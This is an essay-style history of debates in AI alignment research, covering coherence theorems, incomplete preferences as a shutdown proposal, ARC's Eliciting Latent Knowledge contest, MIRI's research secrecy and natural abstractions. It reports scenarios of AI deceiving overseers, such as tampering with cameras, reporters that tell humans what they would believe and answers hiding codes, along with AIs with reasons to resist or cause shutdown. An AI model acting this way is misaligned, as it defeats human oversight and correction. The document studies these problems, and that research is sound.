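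The alignment researcher John Wentworth had already argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that gaps in an agent's preferences can be harmless. He described an agent that prefers mushroom pizza when it has mushroom and anchovy when it has anchovy. It never trades one for the other, so nobody can exploit it, but no utility function over toppings describes its preferences. Wentworth had started by asking what financial markets maximise. He concluded that a market of utility-maximising traders need not maximise a utility function itself, and that researchers could model an agent with gaps as a committee of "subagents".

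### Checking the theorems

Thornley, then a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, went through the theorems people had cited. None of them states that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. Dominated strategies do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, or in similar theorems by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey. Cox's theorem and "Dutch book" arguments, in which a bookmaker can guarantee that someone with inconsistent probabilities loses money, restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

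Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro and quoted more than a dozen papers and posts that contain it. They include Shah's critique, because Shah had accepted the premise about dominated strategies and disputed only what follows from it. Anyone could have found the mistake by looking up the theorems, but by Thornley's account it went uncorrected for over a decade. People had cited the theorems mostly as background, and commenters tend to argue with a post's conclusion.

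The coherence argument might still work if there were a money pump against gaps. Thornley took one from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between B and each of the others. It knows in advance that it will face these choices:

1. It can take A or go on to a second choice. It does not prefer A to B, so it may go on.
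2. It can now take B or A-minus. It does not prefer B to A-minus, so it may take A-minus.

The agent ends up with the egg alone when it could have had the egg and a dollar, but nothing forced it to. Thornley proposed a rule that prevents the loss: the agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg and the dollar at the first step, so at the second step the rule excludes the egg alone. That leaves the album, which the agent does not consider worse than the egg and the dollar.

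Thornley proved that the rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turns down A at the first step, and at the second step the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. If the only alternative, Y, is worse than X, then by transitivity Y is also worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that everything available at the second step was worse than A, so it would have taken A at the first.

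In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson presented a stronger money pump, meant to trap the agent at every step. It relies on the principle that what is rational now does not depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach. Thornley replied that Gustafsson was writing about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction, and a capable AI might follow the rule. LessWrong users were unlikely to insist on Gustafsson's principle, since they had spent years defending agents that pay Omega after losing a coin toss because of what would have happened had they won.

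### How commenters changed the argument

Much of the thread under Thornley's post was about its title. One commenter compared the title to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem has assumptions. Thornley answered that people could define "coherence theorem" however they liked, but on any definition either the premise would be false or the conclusion would not follow.

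Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. He wrote that if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. Thornley replied that under the rule, the agent does object. Yudkowsky then argued that a rock also avoids dominated strategies, because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of something the agent would actually do. Thornley said a rock could count as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. Readers asked Yudkowsky how the agent in the post was dominated, and repeated the question when he did not answer.

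The narrower technical objections had more effect. Suppose you turn down a sure $50 for a lottery ticket that will probably pay $200. The ticket loses, and someone offers you $49. Under the original rule you must refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 you declined. When a commenter raised a case of this kind, Thornley agreed and narrowed the rule, which left the main argument intact. The revised rule applies only if the agent has not learned the outcome of any gamble between the earlier choice and the later one.

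Another commenter's counterexample concerned transitivity. An agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. It picks C over A, then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. Thornley replied that an agent that knew what was coming would take A at the start. But he admitted he had become less convinced that a real AI would know its future offers, so there might be reason to expect transitive preferences. The commenter then pointed out that even the well-informed agent would pay a penny to take A immediately and avoid the later options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, although it is not a dominated strategy.

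They also discussed a weaker theorem that might replace the missing one. Under it, an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences would behave as though it picked a utility function at random before each game and followed it throughout. Thornley thought this roughly matched a result in an existing paper.

A further objection was that after enough varied choices, an agent following the rule must act as if it had no gaps in its preferences, because each option it turns down rules out more options. Thornley's side of the thread accepted this but noted that it might take a very long time or never happen. An agent that has picked A over B must then pick A over a slightly worse version of B, but it can still have a gap between A and a slightly better version of B.

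### Wentworth changes his mind

Thornley also entered the AI Alignment Awards contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept shutdown. Wentworth thought the entry was excellent, and it gave him a reason to finish an old argument. More than a year earlier, "Nate", presumably Nate Soares, had persuaded him that *Why Subagents?* was wrong, but neither had written this up because it did not seem important enough.

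Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, retracted the earlier claim and replaced it with the claim that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to close them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John values pepperoni at 3, mushroom at 2 and anchovy at 1. David values anchovy at 3, pepperoni at 2 and mushroom at 1. Both would swap mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

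They can do better by signing a contract in advance. Suppose that over many evenings they expect 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 40 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John agrees never to veto the first kind of swap, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his veto on the second. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, but 20 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, so John and David each gain 20 points.

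Wentworth and Lorell generalised this to any agent that prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. Such an agent can do better by its original preferences if it commits, at random if necessary, to a more complete set. Once it can make no more improvements of this kind, a utility function describes it.

They presented the argument as a sketch and listed its weaknesses. John and David plan for the future when they sign a contract but not when they trade. If they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no odds that suit both. The model also assumes that an agent keeps what it has unless offered something it prefers. Thornley had already criticised that policy, because an agent that refuses to swap A for B can miss a later chance to swap B for something better than A. His own agents may trade in either direction between two options when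 they prefer neither, so the pizza argument does not apply to them without further work.

Wentworth reversed his position more clearly than anyone else in this dispute, and he said who had prompted the change. But he received the objection privately, and it might have stayed private if Thornley's entry had not made the question matter.

### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Thornley set out the proposal at length in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He wanted agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proved a theorem that shows precisely why such agents are hard to design, and used it to propose a solution, which was to train agents to have incomplete preferences.

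Suppose an AI runs a chair factory and might be shut down at noon or at midnight. If it prefers midnight, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button at noon. Making it indifferent is not enough, because one extra chair on either side would break the tie and give it a reason to cause or prevent the button press. If its preferences instead have a gap between the two times, extra chairs on one side do not create a preference. The AI remains useful because it still prefers more chairs to fewer when the shutdown time is the same.

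Thornley suggested creating the gap by changing the rewards in training so that the agent chooses at random between courses of action of different lengths, which he took as a sign that it has no preference between them. He argued that this condition should be easier to instil than full alignment with human values, or even a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown, because it is simpler and, unlike them, does not depend on complicated human preferences.

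Wentworth and Lorell had already called their result bad news for such plans. In the factory example, the AI prefers a productive day that ends at midnight to an unproductive one, but has a preferential gap between each of these and shutdown at noon. By their argument, it could gain by committing, with some probability, to prefer shutdown at noon to the unproductive day and, with some other probability, to prefer the productive day to shutdown at noon. The first commitment would give it a reason to cause shutdown, and the second a reason to resist it. The proposal therefore needs a reason to think that the AI will not rewrite its preferences in this way, and a proof that it can avoid money pumps does not provide one.

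Thornley kept the question and the basic method, and published *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* in September 2025. Wentworth went on to work out what coherence does imply, and in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) he proved a result for a simple world in which each action has one certain outcome and the agent cares only about the state at a final time. The second restriction also excludes Shah's twitching machine, since the agent values where it ends up and not how it gets there. The dispute about gaps was still going in February 2026, when commenters linked to *Why Not Subagents?* from older threads on subagents and shutdown.

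### The guarded diamond

Paul Christiano, who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, later founded the Alignment Research Center, which worked by searching for counterexamples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem it introduces with an AI that operates the defences of a vault holding a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. Most plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge the predicted videos instead, and the AI carries out plans whose videos look good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can look as good as one that protects the diamond.

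The predictor must have some information about the tampering, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it only on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of those cases.

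A "direct translator" converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person, and people cannot label those cases. If the trainers ever label an easy case wrongly, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistake.

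*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies the idea to a chatbot. A model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe will answer yes when asked whether it is now completely honest.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas with a game for two roles, which one person can also play alone:

1. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter.
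2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works.
3. The builder explains what an honest reporter would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the same training could produce.

The builder then changes the proposal or starts again. The breaker's world must be possible but need not be likely. In the main example, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Christiano and colleagues expected real systems to be much messier, but a predictor could work this way. They wanted a method that would not fail if it did.

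In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited the public to play as builders. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that survived every counterexample published so far. A proposal could win without solving the problem, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it. The rules listed nine features of the worst case. For instance, translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones could be arbitrarily complicated, while simulating a human was comparatively easy, and some tampering might never be detected. The centre also warned that the breaker would usually look for a model that does exactly what its training rewards.

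This was a more organised filter than an ordinary comment thread. The centre promised to answer rough outlines by email, and new entries had to deal with any counterexample it had posted in the comments. Some of the judging still took place on the forums. One entrant posted two rough ideas under the LessWrong version of the announcement so that the centre could explain publicly why it thought existing counterexamples covered them.

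Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the centre assessed 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave 8 of them a total of $70,000. One winner commented under the announcement that they would have been about half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested that the centre give Viteri a quarter of the prize.

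### How the proposals failed

The centre received 197 proposals in total. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. The prizewinners included Demski and Karnofsky, who in 2012 had asked what MIRI's mathematics was for.

The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A human simulator leaves out what the human cannot see, so its answers should help less. The breaker first replied that the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Builders answered by restricting the reporter to short answers and checking these for consistency. The breaker then had the reporter hide the code in facts that the human cannot check, such as what is happening on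 the dark side of the moon. Entrants could exclude irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the human is also unsure about many relevant facts. The centre acknowledged that this reply needed an additional pessimistic assumption, so it gave these entries prizes.

Another winner, Sam Marks, proposed penalising the reporter in training when its answers jump although the situation has barely changed. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the diamond, and does it faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it. What happens in the room has hardly changed since the ninth, but a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The breaker answered that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that greatly alters the meaning,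 and that an honest translator's answers would then jump too.

Other groups of proposals failed as follows:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state like a roll of dice to pick one of the situations a human would find plausible |
| Reject reporters that would help to predict human beliefs | The reporter contains a human simulator so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to another task |
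| Penalise the reporter for consulting many parts of the predictor | Working out what the human will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The most compact summary keeps only what a human would have concluded |
| Change the predictor's state to alter one answer, then check that the other answers make sense | The reporter treats the change as a coded instruction and simulates a human who imagines that situation |
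| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor adopts a new way of representing the world, and simulating a human is easier than learning to translate it |

Most of these counterexamples rely on the assumption that simulating a human is simpler or faster than translating honestly. If an entrant could not show that this assumption was false, one of the counterexamples was likely to defeat their proposal. This may be why the centre found more overlap between entries than it had expected.

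### What a worst-case test throws away

The breaker's cases show only that a training method isn't guaranteed to work, whereas a counterexample to a theorem disproves it. A method that fails for one strange predictor might still work for nearly every system that anyone builds, and several imperfect methods might work well together. The contest had no way to reward an idea for being useful most of the time. A reader who had commented on a draft of the 2021 report observed that the centre itself seemed to regard most of the builder's moves as helpful, and that its practical suggestions combined several of them.

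The centre partly agreed. It wrote that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign that a proposal lacked value, and that its standards had changed between the two halves of the contest. It also expected that in practice the best way to compress a predictor's state would involve honest translation in some places. But Christiano and colleagues insisted on the worst case because nobody knows how future systems will represent the world, and because simple imaginary cases let researchers reject a bad method in an afternoon instead of waiting for an experiment. They also thought it would be odd if a method that worked on a messy real system failed on a tidy one.

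Counterexamples are good for finding a method's weaknesses but are less convincing as a reason to discard it. According to one commenter, MIRI doubted that a worst-case solution existed and preferred to encourage AI designs whose thinking resembles human thinking, which would make the problem easier.

### After the contest

The 2021 report had predicted significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. A member of the centre was asked about this after the contest and said that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed a fundamental obstacle. They put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three, and did not plan to move to an easier version until a counterexample showed the original was impossible.

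The Alignment Research Center's next major paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, was more abstract. The centre described it as a study of an open problem "currently central" to its approach. People often estimate by assuming that two things are unrelated until they learn otherwise. If half of all days are windy and a tenth are frosty, a first guess is that one day in twenty is both. Someone who learns that frost tends to come on still nights will lower that guess. The centre wanted a precise, general account of such reasoning. Its goal was the same, but its method had changed and was now closer to the kind of mathematics that MIRI had worked on.

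The contest may have contributed to the change by exhausting the obvious alternatives, but the centre did not credit any entry for it. The centre said that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, though several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen.

Entrants reported a clearer effect on themselves. The centre had said a major purpose of the prizes was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. One entrant, who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, wrote that most of the value came from watching the builder and breaker at work. Another spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals good enough for a prize. They did not think any would substantially advance alignment, but said they now understood the report well enough to nitpick it.

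## 2018 to 2025: closed research, shorter timelines and the demand for experiments

While the Alignment Research Center was paying outsiders for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, MIRI was keeping most of its own new ideas private, so forum readers could not criticise them. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

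### Why MIRI stopped publishing

The policy covered most of MIRI's work, including a programme begun in 2017. In that programme, MIRI staff were writing software to test their intuitions and hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of training neural networks through many small corrections. They wanted an alternative that would let people understand a system and choose its goals from the start. Soares described this work as attacking the same sort of problem as agent foundations from new angles. Both were meant to achieve "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

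He thought half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, but other scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Writing explanations also took time away from research that MIRI was in a hurry to do.

The institute also worried that an insight about alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result instead of a single rounded number. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Nobody could tell in advance which example a new idea would resemble. Soares said he and his colleagues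 had been flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not checked, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing.

Soares's account refers to critics only indirectly. He wrote that he kept meeting "deep misunderstandings" among people who had read MIRI's papers and tried to infer its motives, and he concluded that they were not getting much from his explanations anyway. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had asked in 2016 what the papers were for. Soares did not mention the reviewers, but he treated that kind of puzzlement as a sign that MIRI would lose little by explaining less.

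He admitted that secrecy would mean less scientific feedback for MIRI from visitors and from researchers elsewhere, and would make it harder to recruit staff and raise money. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought the research would still go faster overall.

### What became of the closed research

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to end soon. He then wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. One reason for giving up was that he thought the work was moving too slowly to be ready before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived.

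Soares did not credit any outside objection, and MIRI's leaders remained just as pessimistic about the approaches other researchers preferred. Because the technical details were private, outsiders could not help determine which of his three explanations was right.

Some theory had stayed public. MIRI thought its most interesting published work of 2020 was Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" and Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism". Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism is about reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true state of the world. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee gave the personal view that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", and that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially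 nothing. The failed push was less open, but it was also more speculative and needed more people, so openness may not explain the difference in results.

Demski, who worked at MIRI through these years, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. His impression was that this slowed the work significantly, though he added that some people at MIRI thought the opposite. He also couldn't see how secret work was supposed to affect the world. The idea had always been that if MIRI found something good enough, "something would happen", but nobody had made clear to him what that would be.

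Soares had argued that early scientific work often comes from solitary or isolated people. A LessWrong reader later complicated this claim by pointing out that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters in his lifetime and Einstein sent more than 14,500, though the reader did not know how many were technical. Even if most were, writing to a chosen colleague is very different from posting in public, so the figures are better evidence for the value of conversation than for the value of forums.

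### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned towards policy and public persuasion in 2023, according to its end-of-year update for 2024. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI's leaders had become "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development.

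In June, MIRI announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI improved, they had come to doubt that such work would start "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or handling its money and administration while it raised its own funds, but decided to part ways.

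MIRI credited no critic in any of these announcements. Its reason for changing course resembles the objection about short timelines that Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised in 2016. But MIRI kept the team for eight years after hearing that objection, and it cited progress in AI when it changed course. That progress therefore explains the change better than the advisers' argument does.

LessWrong users discussed the decision only after MIRI had made it. In comments on the site's copy of *MIRI updates*, one user asked for a post-mortem on the team's work, and another asked why an organisation that wanted governments to pause AI would drop the research that people were supposed to do during the pause. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had not had "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular". The employee personally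 thought it was good that the research existed.

Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision. They thought the theory might be crucial, and wanted it ready in case AI systems became able to help with alignment research. They dropped the letter after talking to the team, because they now believed the team's members would be better off raising their own money than working for people who had lost hope in them.

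Demski changed employers but planned to keep studying "tiling", the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties such as safety. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on. He hoped to use the same mathematics to work out when people can justifiably trust an AI. The main change he planned was to write more on the forums and open some of his research calls to the public.

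A researcher whom MIRI had once supported later wrote that its retreat had also discouraged people elsewhere. According to the researcher, when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. The researcher thought MIRI had made solid contributions but had been too much of an echo chamber and had neglected earlier research out of hubris. If this is right, MIRI's loss of confidence discouraged people from pursuing a line of research that no one had refuted.

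### Wentworth's post-mortem

That researcher was commenting on a broader complaint. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) compared most people in the field to a drunk who has lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth argued that researchers work on easy problems instead of problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth explained this mainly by selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are new to the field and each have a few months' funding. Alice tries to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. She comes to understand why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some small, tangible results, so his funders keep paying him and he carries on, although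 it is very hard to measure whether his work has made anyone safer. After this has happened enough times, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems. Wentworth granted that these could turn out to be the right problems, though he did not think so.

His second explanation was psychological. Carol, who is also studying latent knowledge, notices that tampering with a sensor could make a problem undetectable. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors, but she sees no way to begin, flinches, and returns to something easier. She can justify this by saying that the easier version will still be useful, but she usually doesn't need to, because the people around her treat her work as worthwhile.

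Wentworth blamed recruitment through effective altruist student groups, which he thought brought in ordinary science undergraduates who lacked the technical background to make progress on the hard problems. He wanted people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, in a community mostly separate from the existing one.

If his argument is right, the forums' filter is harmful, because people who understand a good counterexample give up, as Alice did, while those whose projects are too modest to refute stay and become the next reviewers. Karma could not correct this, because votes are part of what encourages Carol to stay.

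Wentworth assumed that most researchers were working on the wrong things. He linked to earlier posts arguing for this and asked readers not to repeat the argument in the comments. His model fits some of the cases covered so far better than others. MIRI behaved much like Alice, since it decided it was not making progress on a hard problem and moved into governance. The Alignment Research Center instead went on to more abstract mathematics after its contest failed to produce a solution.

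One reader's experience supports his point about recruitment. A physics doctoral student who wanted to work on alignment wrote that their only lead was to apply to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and that this "sounds like a great way to end up doing streetlight research".

### Replies to the post-mortem

The AI researcher Leo Gao agreed with Wentworth that much of the practical work was aimed at easy problems, but replied that this did not mean the whole field had gone wrong. He argued that most work in any field is bad, and that a few people do good work anyway. He also gave the example of researchers who studied language with older methods. They had long insisted that neural networks learned only surface patterns and were no step towards real understanding, a position that became harder to defend as the networks improved.

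Wentworth answered that the problem was the popularity of bad work, not its quantity. He proposed asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem. Gao pointed out that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper showing that models improve predictably with size, yet both turned out to matter. Nobody could have known at the time whether GPT-2 was a first step or an amusement, and Gao thought the same was true of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Wentworth agreed about interpretability, and said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if people had ten times as long as they seemed to have. This was a large exception to a claim about the whole field, though he said he had never counted interpretability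 as part of the practical work he was criticising.

Another commenter criticised the example of Alice and Bob. Wentworth had written that Alice "correctly realized" that she was getting nowhere, but the commenter did not think that worst-case objections to eliciting latent knowledge, or to debate, ruled out a solution that combined several imperfect methods. Nobody had proved such a solution impossible. This is the most damaging reply, because the example works only if Alice was right to leave and Bob was wrong to stay.

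Wentworth had praised ILIAD, a theory conference, as a place where people worked on the right problems. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of its organisers, responded with a parody in which a researcher named John has to choose between engaging carefully with other people's work and dismissing it provocatively. John chooses dismissal because he can do it from his armchair.

Readers were still divided over Wentworth's post when LessWrong held its annual Review of posts from 2024. One reviewer gave it −4 points, saying that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in MATS, and that much of what he called looking under the streetlight was a sensible preference for tractable problems. The reviewer guessed that the post had earned 328 karma only because it was so provocative, which would mean that readers had rewarded something other than accuracy.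 Another reviewer gave it +4 and found its description of flinching insightful, but thought people could also do great work by following their curiosity without confronting the main problem directly.

### Altair's case against experiments

A self-described outsider to the field replied to Wentworth that theorists had no reliable sign that their work was heading towards something useful. The critic wrote that on some days they were "half-tempted to believe" that the theorists were the ones under the streetlight, because mathematics made their claims look more rigorous than they were.

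The same critic wrote the top-voted reply to *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, an August 2025 post in which Alex Altair tried to explain the subject after a little over three years working on it. Altair wrote that people often asked what experiments he planned, and that it felt like being asked why he hadn't soldered up a prototype. He spent his time reading mathematics books, pacing about and trying to prove theorems.

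Altair gave several reasons. The powerful agents he wanted to understand did not exist yet, and building one to study would be too dangerous. Existing AI models did not show the phenomenon he was interested in. He also thought he had enough data. Chemists need experiments because everyday observation fits many theories of matter, but he believed that people already had enough experience of agents and needed only to understand it.

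His model was the theory of computation. Once mathematicians had a good definition of computing, they could prove important results without using a machine. He thought that people in Charles Babbage's time, a century before electronic computers, could have worked out the theory without knowing anything about transistors if they had needed it to save the world.

In a reply longer than the post, the critic accepted that simple mathematics describes the physical world very well, but argued that for every model that works there are countless similar ones that don't, and that we can only tell them apart by observation. The critic added that people remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest. The critic also suggested that computation might be a rare case of an everyday idea with a neat formal definition, and that Altair was assuming agency was another.

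The critic also disputed that there was nothing to test. Humans are intelligent and pursue goals some of the time, and anyone can run cheap experiments on current AI models. The critic doubted that a theory of agents that covers neither would cover the first dangerous AI, which might be just as messy. The critic wanted to know in which respects, if any, such systems behave like agents, and thought that answering this required facts Altair did not yet have.

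### Examples from the history of science

The commenter aysja objected to the claim that science without constant testing almost always fails. Einstein used a thought experiment to work out that simultaneity is relative, Galileo reached several of his basic concepts by reasoning, and Schrödinger predicted that the material of heredity would be an "aperiodic crystal", a regular structure without exact repetition, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that the few theories that succeed have been valuable enough to justify those that fail.

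The critic answered that these ideas had succeeded because scientists went on to test them and throw out the bad versions. That is a fair answer, but the tests often came well after the thinking. The examples therefore show that a theorist can usefully begin without experiments, though not how long it is safe to continue without them.

Altair's best example was that Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in order to build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one recalled from a biography that Turing had been trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Altair said he was not very confident and was glad to have it flagged. The correction weakens his claim that agent foundations belongs to a third kind of research, aimed at a practical problem yet independent of experiments, though it doesn't weaken the idea that mathematics can prove useful later. If the readers are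 right, Turing was doing ordinary mathematics that turned out to be useful, and the critic had already explained why such cases are a poor guide.

Another reader, Mateusz Bagiński, had first wanted theorists to prove something surprising about a class of agents that includes humans and then check it on people. The comparison with computing persuaded him that paper and whiteboards might be enough. But he pointed out that agency might instead resemble the systems studied in complex systems research, about which theorists can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest. Biologists, for example, found a regular relationship between animals' size and their metabolism, and theorists later derived it from how networks distribute resources through the body. If agency is like that, an experiment is useful even before there is a theory to test, because it may turn up something that needs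 explaining. Altair's argument that he already had enough data does not rule this out.

### Tests on language models

Under pressure, Altair described his aims in a way that brought him closer to his critics. A reader, Nate Showell, had compared agent foundations to string theory, which deals with energies too high for any foreseeable experiment. Altair replied that he was trying to build a theory "that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems", not studying idealised superintelligences. Showell asked to see some predictions. That reply is hard to reconcile with Altair's statement in the post that existing models do not display what he studies.

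Cole Wyeth, a mathematical researcher, offered one. It starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. Wyeth had predicted that a language model would do reasonably well on sequences generated by random programs, using only the examples in its prompt, without extra training. He reported that it apparently does. He also cited work by Peter Bloem in which first training a model on a similar artificial task made it better at predicting ordinary text.

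These results show that people can test at least some of this theory on current systems. But they concern how a system learns to predict, while Showell and the critic had asked about goals and agency. Wyeth himself called the connection very loose and said he was working on a better example.

Altair did not change his method in response to the thread. He explained that by "experiments" he had meant things like running machine learning code, not all contact with reality. He said he constantly worried whether his assumptions matched the world, and would look for concrete applications once he had a theory with strong claims. When the critic asked why the field deserved money or status, Altair answered that reducing the risk from AI was the entire purpose of his research. The critic believed him and withdrew any suggestion that he should not be funded, but still did not see how the work would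 help.

Another reader replied with a post, *Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science*, and suggested that the argument was really about induction and deduction. Altair said he would not be surprised if he needed a few more years before he had anything to test. MIRI had parted with its own team a year earlier because its leaders doubted there was that much time.

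## 2021 to 2025: the natural abstractions programme and an error in a proof

When Wentworth complained that most alignment researchers avoided the hard problems, he was running his own theoretical programme, which he had worked on since about 2020 and published mainly as LessWrong posts. In 2023 three researchers criticised the whole programme at length, and in 2025 two others found an error in one of its proofs. The second objection was far narrower, but its effects are much easier to trace.

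### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a small summary of a complicated system. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) uses the example of a computer. A physicist could in principle track every electron in its chips, but the voltages at certain points are nearly as good for predicting what the machine will do. A programmer can ignore the voltages too and think about logical operations. Each step discards almost all the information and keeps the part useful for prediction.

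Wentworth hypothesises that the physical world allows good summaries of this kind, and that very different minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, this is because only a little of the information in a system affects anything far away. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is heading but not the position of each hair, because noise wipes out the effects of a hair's movement before they reach the mouse. The same would be true of a robot or a bird watching the cat for some other purpose.

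If the hypothesis is true, alignment may be easier. People want AI systems to protect things like families and forests, but they cannot specify these as arrangements of atoms. An AI that forms the same abstractions as people would contain something that corresponds to "forest", and researchers could look for it. In its contest, the Alignment Research Center had assumed the opposite worst case, in which translating between an AI's concepts and human ones might be arbitrarily complicated.

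### The 2023 critique

Chan, Lang and Jenner posted their critique in March 2023. They had first met Wentworth to check that they understood him, and had shown him a draft. They divided the hypothesis into two claims. The first, which mostly has to be tested by experiment, is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The second is that a particular mathematical theory describes those abstractions as functions of information that is conserved or that appears redundantly in many places.

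Wentworth had stated most of his definitions and theorems informally, over a long series of posts, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a result. Before criticising the theorems, the three wrote some of them out formally, which is more work than most forum critics do on the ideas they criticise. Lang formally proved one, and Chan proved the "telephone theorem", which is about the information that survives a long chain of noisy steps.

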